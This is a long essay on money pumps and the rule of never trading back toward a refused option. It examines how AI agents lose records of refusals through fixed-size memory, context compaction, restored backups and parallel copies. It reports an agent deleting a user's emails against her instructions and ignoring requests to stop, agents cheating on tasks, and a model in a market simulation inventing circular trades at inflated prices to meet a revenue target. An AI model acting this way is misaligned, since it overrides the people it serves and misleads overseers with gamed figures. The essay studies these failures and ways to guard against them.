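Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ, output = Sₜᵀqₜ.

If the query exactly matches one key, kⱼ, which has length 1, the output is vⱼ plus (kᵢ · kⱼ)vᵢ for every other entry i. The extra terms disappear only if the other keys are at right angles to kⱼ. A set of keys that are all at right angles to one another can't have more keys than each key has numbers, so old refusals get mixed together as the table fills up. Newer versions reduce this interference by erasing some old content, which may include a refusal the agent still needs.

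The problem of the two histories also arises with a fixed-size memory. By Salant's result, an agent needs a separate memory state for every history it must tell apart. With too few states, it will sometimes accept a forbidden option or refuse a permitted one.

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) studied a model that also has a fixed-size memory. They proved that the memory needed for reliable recall is proportional to the number of facts multiplied by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Remembering twice as many refusals therefore takes about twice as much memory, while a much larger range of possible items adds comparatively little.

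Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured this capacity by giving models pairs of tokens and asking for the second token of each pair. A table of S numbers could hold about S/32 pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and about S/36 with a vocabulary four times as large. They then trained a single layer with the table size used in their language models, and it recalled 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. That is far more than the 252 undominated refusals that ten yes-or-no criteria can produce, although a refusal may take several tokens to describe.

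For lists of this size, ordinary training is therefore a greater obstacle than capacity, because it doesn't reliably teach these models to use the capacity they have. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave language models a passage of 2,048 tokens and tested how well they could predict each token when the passage was repeated. A model with ordinary attention predicted 95.4 per cent of the tokens correctly, compared with 56 per cent for one with DeltaNet, a type of linear attention. With passages twice as long, the DeltaNet model did hardly better than if it had never seen the passage.

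After training on copying, DeltaNet reached 99.8 per cent on the longer passages with a table of the same size. Gentler changes to ordinary training, such as repeating some sentences, also improved recall but slightly reduced general language ability.

Ordinary attention also has limits. Without the extra training, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent on the longer passages, where the passage and its copy together exceeded the length used in training. Attention can look up a refusal anywhere in the input, but a model may not do so reliably when the input is longer than those it was trained on.

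Many recent models combine the two designs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released hybrids. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with different mixtures. General language scores hardly changed with the proportion of attention layers, but recall improved with more of them. Most designs came close to or exceeded a full Transformer's recall with one attention layer for every three linear ones. *Every Attention Matters* reports good results from 2025 models with only one attention layer for every four or seven linear ones.

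Attention does most of the retrieval in these hybrids. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) reports that when attention was switched off in three hybrid models, their accuracy at finding a fact hidden in a long text fell to zero. Keeping about 15 per cent of the attention heads, the units that do the matching, was enough for near-perfect retrieval. *Who Asks, Who Answers* finds that the linear layers also contribute, by calculating the query that attention then uses for the lookup.

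*Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) describes attention as good at accurate retrieval and the fixed-size component as good at tracking a changing state. Attention can search a full log of offers, while a fixed-size state is well suited to storing the current holding and a short list of undominated refusals.

These recall tests cover only part of what the rule requires. A tenant who refused a flat that scored (7, 3) must remember it when offered one that scores (5, 1), although the two descriptions may have no words in common. The model may also have to combine two entries, such as "refused 7 Ash Road" and "7 Ash Road scored (7, 3)", before it compares the flats. Researchers call this two-hop reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that none of its hybrids, trained with several proportions of attention, could do this reliably. A record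 that lists each refused option with its scores and price would spare the model that step.

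## How AI agents lose the record of what they refused

A language model can follow the rejected-option rule only if the earlier refusal is in its input when the next offer arrives. In an AI agent, a program calls the model repeatedly, sometimes for hours, and selects the text it sees each time. A refusal can drop out of that text in several ways.

Suppose an agent of this kind trades for the owner of the egg. On Monday it swaps the egg for the album, and on Thursday someone offers the egg minus a dollar. To refuse, the agent must have noticed on Monday that it was turning down the egg, recorded this, and kept the record. On Thursday it must find the record, see that it applies, and obey the rule. If each of these six steps works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, all six work about 74 per cent of the time (0.95⁶).

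### Noticing a refusal

Monday's swap is easy to notice because the owner no longer has the egg. Other refusals leave less trace. An agent that reads fifty listings on a marketplace and buys one has turned down the other forty-nine, perhaps without recording them.

*DyadMem* (2026), a test of memory across several sessions with the same user, separates some of these steps. A model has to capture new memories from each session, update stored ones, recall the right ones, and use them to answer questions. Twenty models did consistently well when the researchers gave them the correct memories, but their scores dropped sharply when they had to do every step themselves. Most of the difficulty therefore comes before the model uses a memory.

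Updating is a particular problem for this rule because it can erase the record of what an agent turned down. Researchers usually want agents to forget what is out of date. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) counts an answer as correct only if it avoids memories that later events have invalidated, and *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests whether an agent acts on the latest value of a fact. This standard is right for possessions, since the owner now has an album and not an egg. But an agent that overwrites "egg" with "album" also deletes the evidence that it gave up the egg. It needs a separate list of things turned down that isn't overwritten when possessions change.

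### What summaries leave out

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a session nears that limit, typically at 90 to 95 per cent, most agent programs ask a model to summarize the work so far, remove the original text, and continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex among the products that have relied on such summaries. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that anything a summary omits does not reach the model later in the session.

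Summary instructions are often short. Those in *RECAP* (2026) specify a handoff note covering progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining steps and any critical data. The program then keeps the original task, the new summary and the agent's most recent action with its result. It removes the previous summary, so if one summary omits Monday's swap, the next cannot restore it. A model might include the swap as a key decision, but it is less likely to record forty-nine listings that the agent did not buy.

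*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly rules disappear from agents' summaries. The agents had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and three rules barred them from copying the original, using the internet, or building on the original's code. Another model then checked which rules each summary still contained. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of them, the tenth 1.93, and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarization instructions asked for constraints that should persist. The results varied widely between models. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest, omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

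The researchers also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary omitted 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build and 36.8 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, though not correctly. An agent can also reread its files to see what it has built, but a prohibition may exist only in the deleted conversation.

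An agent's record of refusals has both disadvantages. The agent can keep trading without it, and although it can check that the owner has an album, it can't check that the owner once turned down an egg. None of the summaries in these studies were about refused trades, so the figures for users' instructions are only a guide.

Such losses may not affect how well an agent does its main task. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, Salle and colleagues found no meaningful difference in scores between compacting at 160,000 tokens and at 380,000, even though compacting earlier produces more summaries. A developer who looked only at the scores would not learn that rules had disappeared. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that errors cannot be detected from the compacted text alone, so an agent reading a summary that mentions no refusals cannot tell whether there were none or the model left them out.

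Some programs also replace the results of old searches and commands with a short placeholder. Anthropic's service offers this feature. An agent that finds offers by searching may then keep a record of the search but lose the items and prices it returned.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Lost in Context Compaction*, inserting instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries and other shortened versions retained 17 per cent of them on average. Most of the summarising models were small, but retention by GPT-5.4-mini, which worked with longer histories, also ranged from 98 per cent down to 6.7 per cent depending on the material. Retention was higher for shorter histories, near 90 per cent for one type of material at 10,000 tokens. It also rose, from 24 to 38 per cent for one model, when the user called an instruction important. An agent could mark its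 own refusals as important, but most would probably still be lost.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to take no action until she told it to. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway, and Yue had to intervene physically after failing to stop it remotely.

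The programmer Simon Willison quotes Yue as explaining that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she sent it new messages telling it to stop.

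Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by giving a similar instruction to an agent that used the open model gpt-oss-120b. They ran 100 sessions and compacted each one when it passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorize any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session, but it made deletions afterwards in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Compaction can therefore cause this kind of failure, whether or not it did in Yue's inbox.

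Agents can behave badly even when no rule is missing. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, agents that cheated had started before the first compaction. Cornelißen (2026), in *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie*, describes an OpenAI research model that abandoned its task after compaction although the summary was correct.

### The same egg in different words

An agent that keeps its whole log still has to find the right entry, and the best models have become much better at this. One common test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce its reply to one of them. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a March comparison, lists a score of 36.6 per cent for GPT-5.4 on conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, scored 96.3 per cent at that length and 100 per cent at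 half that length.

Better recall makes searching old text, instead of relying on a summary, more practical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement introduced a way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when its window fills up.

But a seller can describe the egg in different words. Suppose the agent's note reads "turned down: Fabergé egg", and Thursday's offer is for "a jewelled Easter gift from the Tsar's goldsmith". The descriptions share no important words, so the agent has to know that they may refer to the same object.

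A benchmark called NoLiMa tests this kind of recall. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a long text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two small models:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
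|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 4.0% |

The paper's own method, which changes how the model handles positions in the text, raised the first model's scores to 56.5 and 29.1 per cent. Leading models are far larger, so these scores are weak evidence of how often those models would miss the egg. But they show that small models, which developers may choose because they are cheap, can fail at this even with a short log.

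A trading log is also hard to search because so many entries look alike. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages resembling the question interfere with recall more than random passages do, and that the difference grows as their number increases. An agent that has considered hundreds of eggs and albums at slightly different prices has a log full of such passages.

The agent also needs a reason to check its record, since a seller on Thursday won't ask what it turned down on Monday. Salle and colleagues tried saving the full history to a file before each compaction and giving the file's location in the summary. This did not raise task scores for any model, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on one benchmark fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. They did not report whether the file helped agents keep the rules.

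In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a second model runs at every step and can insert a reminder into the working agent's next input. The agent then doesn't have to decide when to search, but the second model has to recognise the egg.

### Remembering the rule and breaking it

A model can disobey a rule that is in its context. When Wang and colleagues restated the email instruction immediately after compaction, agents still deleted emails without permission in 13 of the 100 sessions.

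Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested separately whether models remember an instruction and whether they obey it. They gave seven models a lasting instruction, such as to answer in exactly three bullet points, and continued the conversation for up to 12 turns. They then split each conversation into two branches, one where the model answered another question and one where it had to restate the instruction. The best model made no errors, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse than the others. In 88.6 per cent of the failures, the model restated the instruction correctly but broke it in its answer. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was still 84.4 per cent.

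Prohibitions may be harder to obey than other instructions. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules during a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 always included a required incident number, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73 per cent at turn 5 to 33 per cent at turn 16. Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

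The rejected-option rule is a prohibition, so a developer might do better to turn part of it into a requirement. Before each trade, the agent would have to list the relevant options it has refused and write down whether it prefers any of them to the offer. Gamage's results suggest that an agent would keep doing this for longer than it would remember a prohibition. But Gamage tested only formatting rules, and an agent could write the comparison correctly and then make the trade anyway.

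### New sessions and restored backups

Many agents begin each session with an empty context and load whatever notes they saved earlier. If the agent ended Monday's session without saving a note about the egg, it starts Thursday with only the information that the owner has an album. The rule then permits it to buy back the egg, because it has no record of having turned one down.

Restoring a backup can erase a refusal even if the agent saved it. OpenClaw's October release notes, *v2026.10.1* (2026), list full backups among the new features. Restoring one returns the agent's notes to an earlier date but does not undo what has happened in the world since.

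Suppose the owner starts with the album, and on Tuesday the agent turns down an offer to swap it for an egg at no charge. On Wednesday a technician fixes a fault by restoring Monday's backup, which erases the agent's record of the refusal. On Thursday the agent swaps the album for an egg and pays a dollar, though it could have had the egg on Tuesday without paying. Nothing seems wrong to the agent, because its notes match what the owner has. If it had made a swap on Tuesday, the restored notes would not have matched the owner's possessions, and the agent could have worked out that a trade was missing.

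*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes maintenance events, such as restorations, during an agent's deployment. It reports that none of the earlier benchmarks it surveyed did so under controlled conditions. Good results on ordinary memory tests therefore don't show that the record of a refusal would survive a restoration.

### Three copies and one loop

A developer can also divide work among several copies of an agent, each with its own context. *Slipstream* (2026) notes that these copies return shorter results to the agent that assigned the work. A result may include the option a copy chose but omit the ones it refused.

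Suppose the candidate in the dean's office has three copies of an agent answering email. They share the candidate's preferences, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and can all see which contract the candidate has now. But each remembers only its own decisions. The dean writes to them in turn:

| Copy | Candidate has | Dean offers, for $20 | Refusals this copy remembers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | None | Accept, turning down A |
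| 2 | C | B | None | Accept, turning down C |
| 3 | B | A | None | Accept, turning down B |

Each copy makes one trade that it prefers and the rejected-option rule permits. Together, the trades return the candidate to contract A with $60 less. A single agent with the whole history would have stopped after the first trade and lost only $20.

The dean can then write to the same copies again, because none of them has turned down the one contract that would make it stop. Copy 1 now remembers turning down A, but the dean is offering it C, which it prefers to A. Copy 2 remembers turning down only C, and it prefers B to C. Copy 3 remembers turning down only B, and it prefers A to B.

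The loop ends only when the fees outweigh a copy's preference. If each copy would pay up to $500 for the contract it prefers, and counts only the fees it has paid itself, the dean can repeat the loop 25 times and collect $1,500. All three copies remember their own decisions perfectly and follow the rule throughout.

This kind of loss does not require circular preferences. One copy can swap the egg for the album, and another, which knows only that the owner has an album, can then trade the album and a dollar for the egg. If the exploiter always sends the same copy the same kind of offer, neither copy remembers turning down a better version of what it is about to accept, apart from the fees it has paid. A single agent following the rule would have kept the album.

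### A ledger and a check in code

A ledger outside the model is a more reliable way to store refusals. The program can add entries to it, but nobody deletes them. Each entry would identify the owner, the option and its price. If a refusal later stops counting, the program adds an entry that cancels it.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler record of this kind. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each message from the user and copied any lasting instruction into a separate list, which the program attached to every compacted history. The list kept 90 to 95 per cent of the instructions. Agents complied in 93 to 96 per cent of tests with the list, compared with about 54 per cent without it. Asking for constraints in the summary itself worked less well. In the hardest setting, summaries kept less than 40 per cent of them even with a specially written prompt, while the list kept 90 per cent.

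However, their model read only what the user wrote, while refusals appear in the agent's actions. If every trade has to pass through one program, that program can record the offers and the agent's answers without relying on a model to detect them. It would still miss listings that the agent read on a website and ignored.

If the same program checks each trade and blocks forbidden ones, the agent can't break the rule by forgetting or ignoring it, as long as it has no other way to trade. In the email experiment, the agents could call the deletion tool directly. A program that required the user's confirmation for each deletion would have stopped all 30 that went ahead, whatever the summaries contained.

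The program still has to query a model to compare an egg with an album, and the answer may depend on how the program describes them. The program also needs to recognise when two descriptions refer to the same thing. Catalogue numbers help, but sellers can leave them out. Even if the program recognises the egg under 95 per cent of descriptions, an exploiter who tries ten unrelated ones has a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

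A ledger can protect against restored backups only if the backup does not include it. Otherwise, a technician who restores Monday's notes also restores Monday's ledger. A ledger may also contain false entries, like any record that others can write to.

Several copies of an agent can share one ledger, but they must take turns using it. Suppose the owner has the album, and one copy is considering a free egg while another is considering the same egg for a dollar. The second copy checks the ledger and finds no refusals. The first copy then turns down the free egg and records this, but the second, having already checked, accepts the worse offer. To prevent this, the program must let only one copy at a time check the ledger, decide and record the result. The others may miss offers while they wait, and if the ledger goes offline, every copy must stop trading or trade without protection.

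## What people and language models do when offered trades in a circle

Researchers have run money pumps on real people, usually with gambles. These pumps exploit an inconsistency called preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported in 1968. Many people choose a gamble with a large chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second gamble.

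A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic records a pump played for points. A student had put prices on these two bets, and had chosen Bet B over Bet A three times out of three:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result | Student's last price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 11 in 36 to win 1,600 | 25 in 36 to lose 150 | 385 | 550 |
| Bet B | 35 in 36 to win 400 | 1 in 36 to lose 100 | 386 | 400 |

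Lichtenstein sold a man Bet A for 550 points, let him swap it for Bet B, and bought Bet B back for 401. He noticed immediately that he was 149 points worse off. He agreed that he might have to change something, but he didn't like any of the options. A price below 400 seemed too low for Bet A, and he still preferred to play Bet B.

The student understood the loss but kept the preferences that caused it. The rejected-option rule would have let him buy Bet A but not swap it for Bet B, because he had given up 550 points and Bet B was worth only 400 to him. The interview ended after one lap, so it doesn't show whether he would have refused a second lap.

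### Why people stop losing

Economists later ran experiments of this kind to study what happens when someone trades against people with these inconsistent preferences (Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, 1985, *Preference reversal and arbitrage*; Chu and Chu, 1990, *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*). *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) explains that Chu and Chu forced such people into cycles of trades that lost them money. The participants quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit.

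Because the trades were compulsory, people couldn't protect themselves by remembering an earlier trade and refusing the next one. They could stop the losses only by changing their choices or prices. The experiment therefore shows that people can repair inconsistent answers, but not whether they would do so if they could refuse trades instead.

People also applied the lesson to new bets. A list of past refusals can't explain this, because nobody had refused the new bets. Loomes and colleagues describe two later studies that suggest people had changed their prices instead. In a 2003 study, people who had been through a money pump put lower prices on long shots, even in hypothetical gambles where the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. A 2007 study found similar effects in people who had only learned about money pumps from hypothetical examples.

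Distrust of the trader doesn't easily explain the hypothetical answers, since nobody could use those answers to take the respondents' money. Distrust may matter more in everyday life. Loomes and colleagues point out that people rarely meet an obvious money pump outside a confidence trick. They think people probably protect themselves more by simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door, than by making their preferences consistent.

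People can also become more consistent without anyone exploiting them. *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (Kim and Hoffman, 2015) found that reversals disappeared when people first watched the lotteries play out. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that playing gambles out changes people's answers even if they receive no money, perhaps because they can keep score. *Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that stable preferences with some random error could explain the results when people had an incentive to report their true prices. Some apparent circles may be mistakes that people correct once they pay more attention.

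Ordinary market experience seems to help less. In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, repeated trading without a money pump reduced the difference between people's buying and selling prices, but it did not reduce preference reversals.

### Circles in language models' choices

Researchers usually look for circles in a language model's preferences by asking it to choose between two options at a time. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that the chance of a circle among three randomly chosen options falls as models get larger, to below 1 per cent in the largest. An exploiter who chooses the items could still find a circle to use. Fifty items form 19,600 groups of three, so a rate of 0.5 per cent would leave 98 circles.

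Language models' choices about money are also fairly consistent. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each pair in a separate session. They checked groups of three choices in which two implied what the third should be. Four models never chose in a circle, seven did so in less than 5 per cent of these groups, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 14 per cent.

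Moral choices are less stable. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) had five models judge which of two moral violations was worse. A single ranking fitted 36 of 60 sets of choices, but only 8 sets followed the ranking at least 90 per cent of the time for every pair. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged all the answers, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking.

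Such averages can hide a weakness, because an exploiter lists the options in each offer in a particular order. Buchanan and Foster also averaged over both orders before they looked for circles. When they gave the models two identical portfolios, nine of the twelve favoured the same label at least 95 per cent of the time on average. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but a model that also picks the first option whenever it has a preferential gap can be exploited even if its preferences contain no circle. The exploiter can list the album first when the model has the egg, then list the egg minus a dollar first when it has the album.

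Circles can also arise when a model switches between several consistent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly gave seven models pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas and factual questions. In one dilemma, where a runaway car must hit someone, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. In most cases, random error around a single ranking could not explain the circles, and a mixture of rankings often predicted the answers better. A model that uses a different ranking for each offer can be exploited like an owner who prefers the album today and the egg tomorrow. It could avoid this by keeping to one ranking throughout a series of trades.

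Training and reasoning also seem to affect how consistently models choose. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama models and found violations of transitivity only in those trained to chat or follow instructions. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models that reason before answering have more consistent preferences. Buchanan and Foster, and Wasson and colleagues, tested models without this reasoning, so their results may overstate how often a reasoning agent would choose in a circle.

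Preferential gaps are harder to measure because most of these tests require the model to pick an option. In Buchanan and Foster's study, a model counts as having complete preferences if it answers with one of the available labels, so the measure can't detect a gap. Sweetening one of the options would be a better test.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) instead gave models someone else's incomplete preferences. In one task, two models almost never answered "can't decide" when that was correct, although they answered every matching question correctly when the preferences did settle it. An agent trading for the egg's owner might likewise invent a preference that the owner doesn't have, and a different one for each offer.

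None of these studies made a model lose anything by trading. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) came closer by calculating the guaranteed profit from betting against the probabilities that 15 models gave for stock returns, though nobody placed the bets. The models answered each question in a separate session. The profit ranged from about 0.2 per cent of the total stake for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 per cent for Mistral Small 3.2. These bets would exploit inconsistent beliefs rather than inconsistent preferences.

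Chadwick and colleagues (2025), cited in Andrews's *Revealed Rationality* (2026), observe that money pumps can exploit circular preferences in language models. No published study appears to have run the same pump on a model with and without its trading history in view.

### An AI shopkeeper and simulated markets

AI agents that run businesses provide some indirect evidence. In 2025 Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Employees talked the agent, nicknamed Claudius, into many discounts. After an employee questioned a 25 per cent staff discount when almost all the customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

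It is unclear why Claudius did not keep to its decision. The shop's full history was too long for its context window, so it relied on notes and may have lost track of the decision. Or it may have remembered the decision and given in anyway, since Anthropic suspects that training it to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests. Claudius was selling goods too cheaply, not paying to get back something it had given up, so the discounts were not a money pump.

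Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, a system for tracking customers and orders, and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A rule against discounts does little good if an agent can give away the same money as refunds or store credits, just as the held-item ban fails if a slightly cheaper egg counts as a new item.

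Anthropic found that requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering was one of the most effective changes, and compared such procedures to institutional memory. But the company changed several things at once, and employees also grew tired of asking for deals, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better records.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates a market in which AI agents run competing coffee roasters. One agent, GPT-6 Astra, had a revenue target and proposed that it and a rival buy each other's coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times what consumers would pay. Both would report more revenue and have as much coffee as before. When GPT-6 Astra also ran the rival, the two agents made trades of this kind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined the proposal, and its runs had no trades at inflated prices. This shows that a model can recognise a pointless circular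 trade on the first day, before it has any past refusals to remember.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders usually kept prices close to an asset's underlying value, while people in similar experiments often produce bubbles. This result doesn't show that a trader would avoid a money pump, because an agent can value the egg correctly and still pay a dollar to get it back.

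### A test with and without the trading history

An experiment could settle this by using the egg and the album. Researchers would tell a model that it is trading for an owner who has a preferential gap between them, which a few dollars either way would not settle. The model would start with the egg and receive 20 offers, alternating between the album and an egg with one more dollar missing. Unlike the people in Chu and Chu's experiment, it could refuse any of them. The researchers would vary the order in which they list the options and compare four conditions:

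- No history: the model sees only what the owner has and the current offer.
- Full history: it also sees every earlier offer and its own answers.
- Refusals only: it sees a short list of what it has turned down.
- Another customer's history: it sees a record of similar trades for someone else.

The main measure would be the average loss per session. If the model loses as much with its full history as without it, it is not using that history. If another customer's history reduces the losses as much as the model's own, the model may simply have become more likely to refuse such trades.

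A similar test could use circles in the model's own preferences. Since these differ between models, researchers would need to compare each loss with what an exploiter could have taken. Economists have a related measure, the money pump index. In an example from *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), a shopper buys basket A for $11 when basket B costs $8. At different prices, the shopper buys B for $9 when A costs $7. A trader could buy both baskets at the lower prices for $15 and sell them to the shopper for $20, gaining $5, or 25 per cent of what the shopper spends.

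The size of the loss would still not show why a model stopped trading. Distrust is a real possibility. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) found that language models often turned down money offered for no inconvenience at all, and some explained that the offer seemed suspicious. A few more offers, made in the same session after the model has swapped the egg for the album, could separate the explanations:

| Why the model refuses | Egg minus a dollar, same seller | Egg plus $1,000, same seller | Egg minus a dollar, new seller | Free choice of album or egg minus a dollar, for a new customer with the same tastes |
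|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected-option rule | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Either |
| Held-item ban | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Either |
| Distrust of the seller | Refuse | Refuse | May accept | Either |
| New preference for the album | Refuse | Accept | Refuse | Album |

The table assumes that the owner prefers the egg plus $1,000 to the album. Researchers would have to repeat the free choice many times, because a model with no preference might pick the album once by chance.

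The same experiment could test Omohundro's prediction that AI systems will repair their own preferences. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) describes a method for finding circles in a model's choices between playing cards, then asking the model whether it wants to change its preferences to remove them. After a money pump, researchers could let the model choose between making that change and adopting the rejected-option rule, then trade with it again to see whether it follows its choice.
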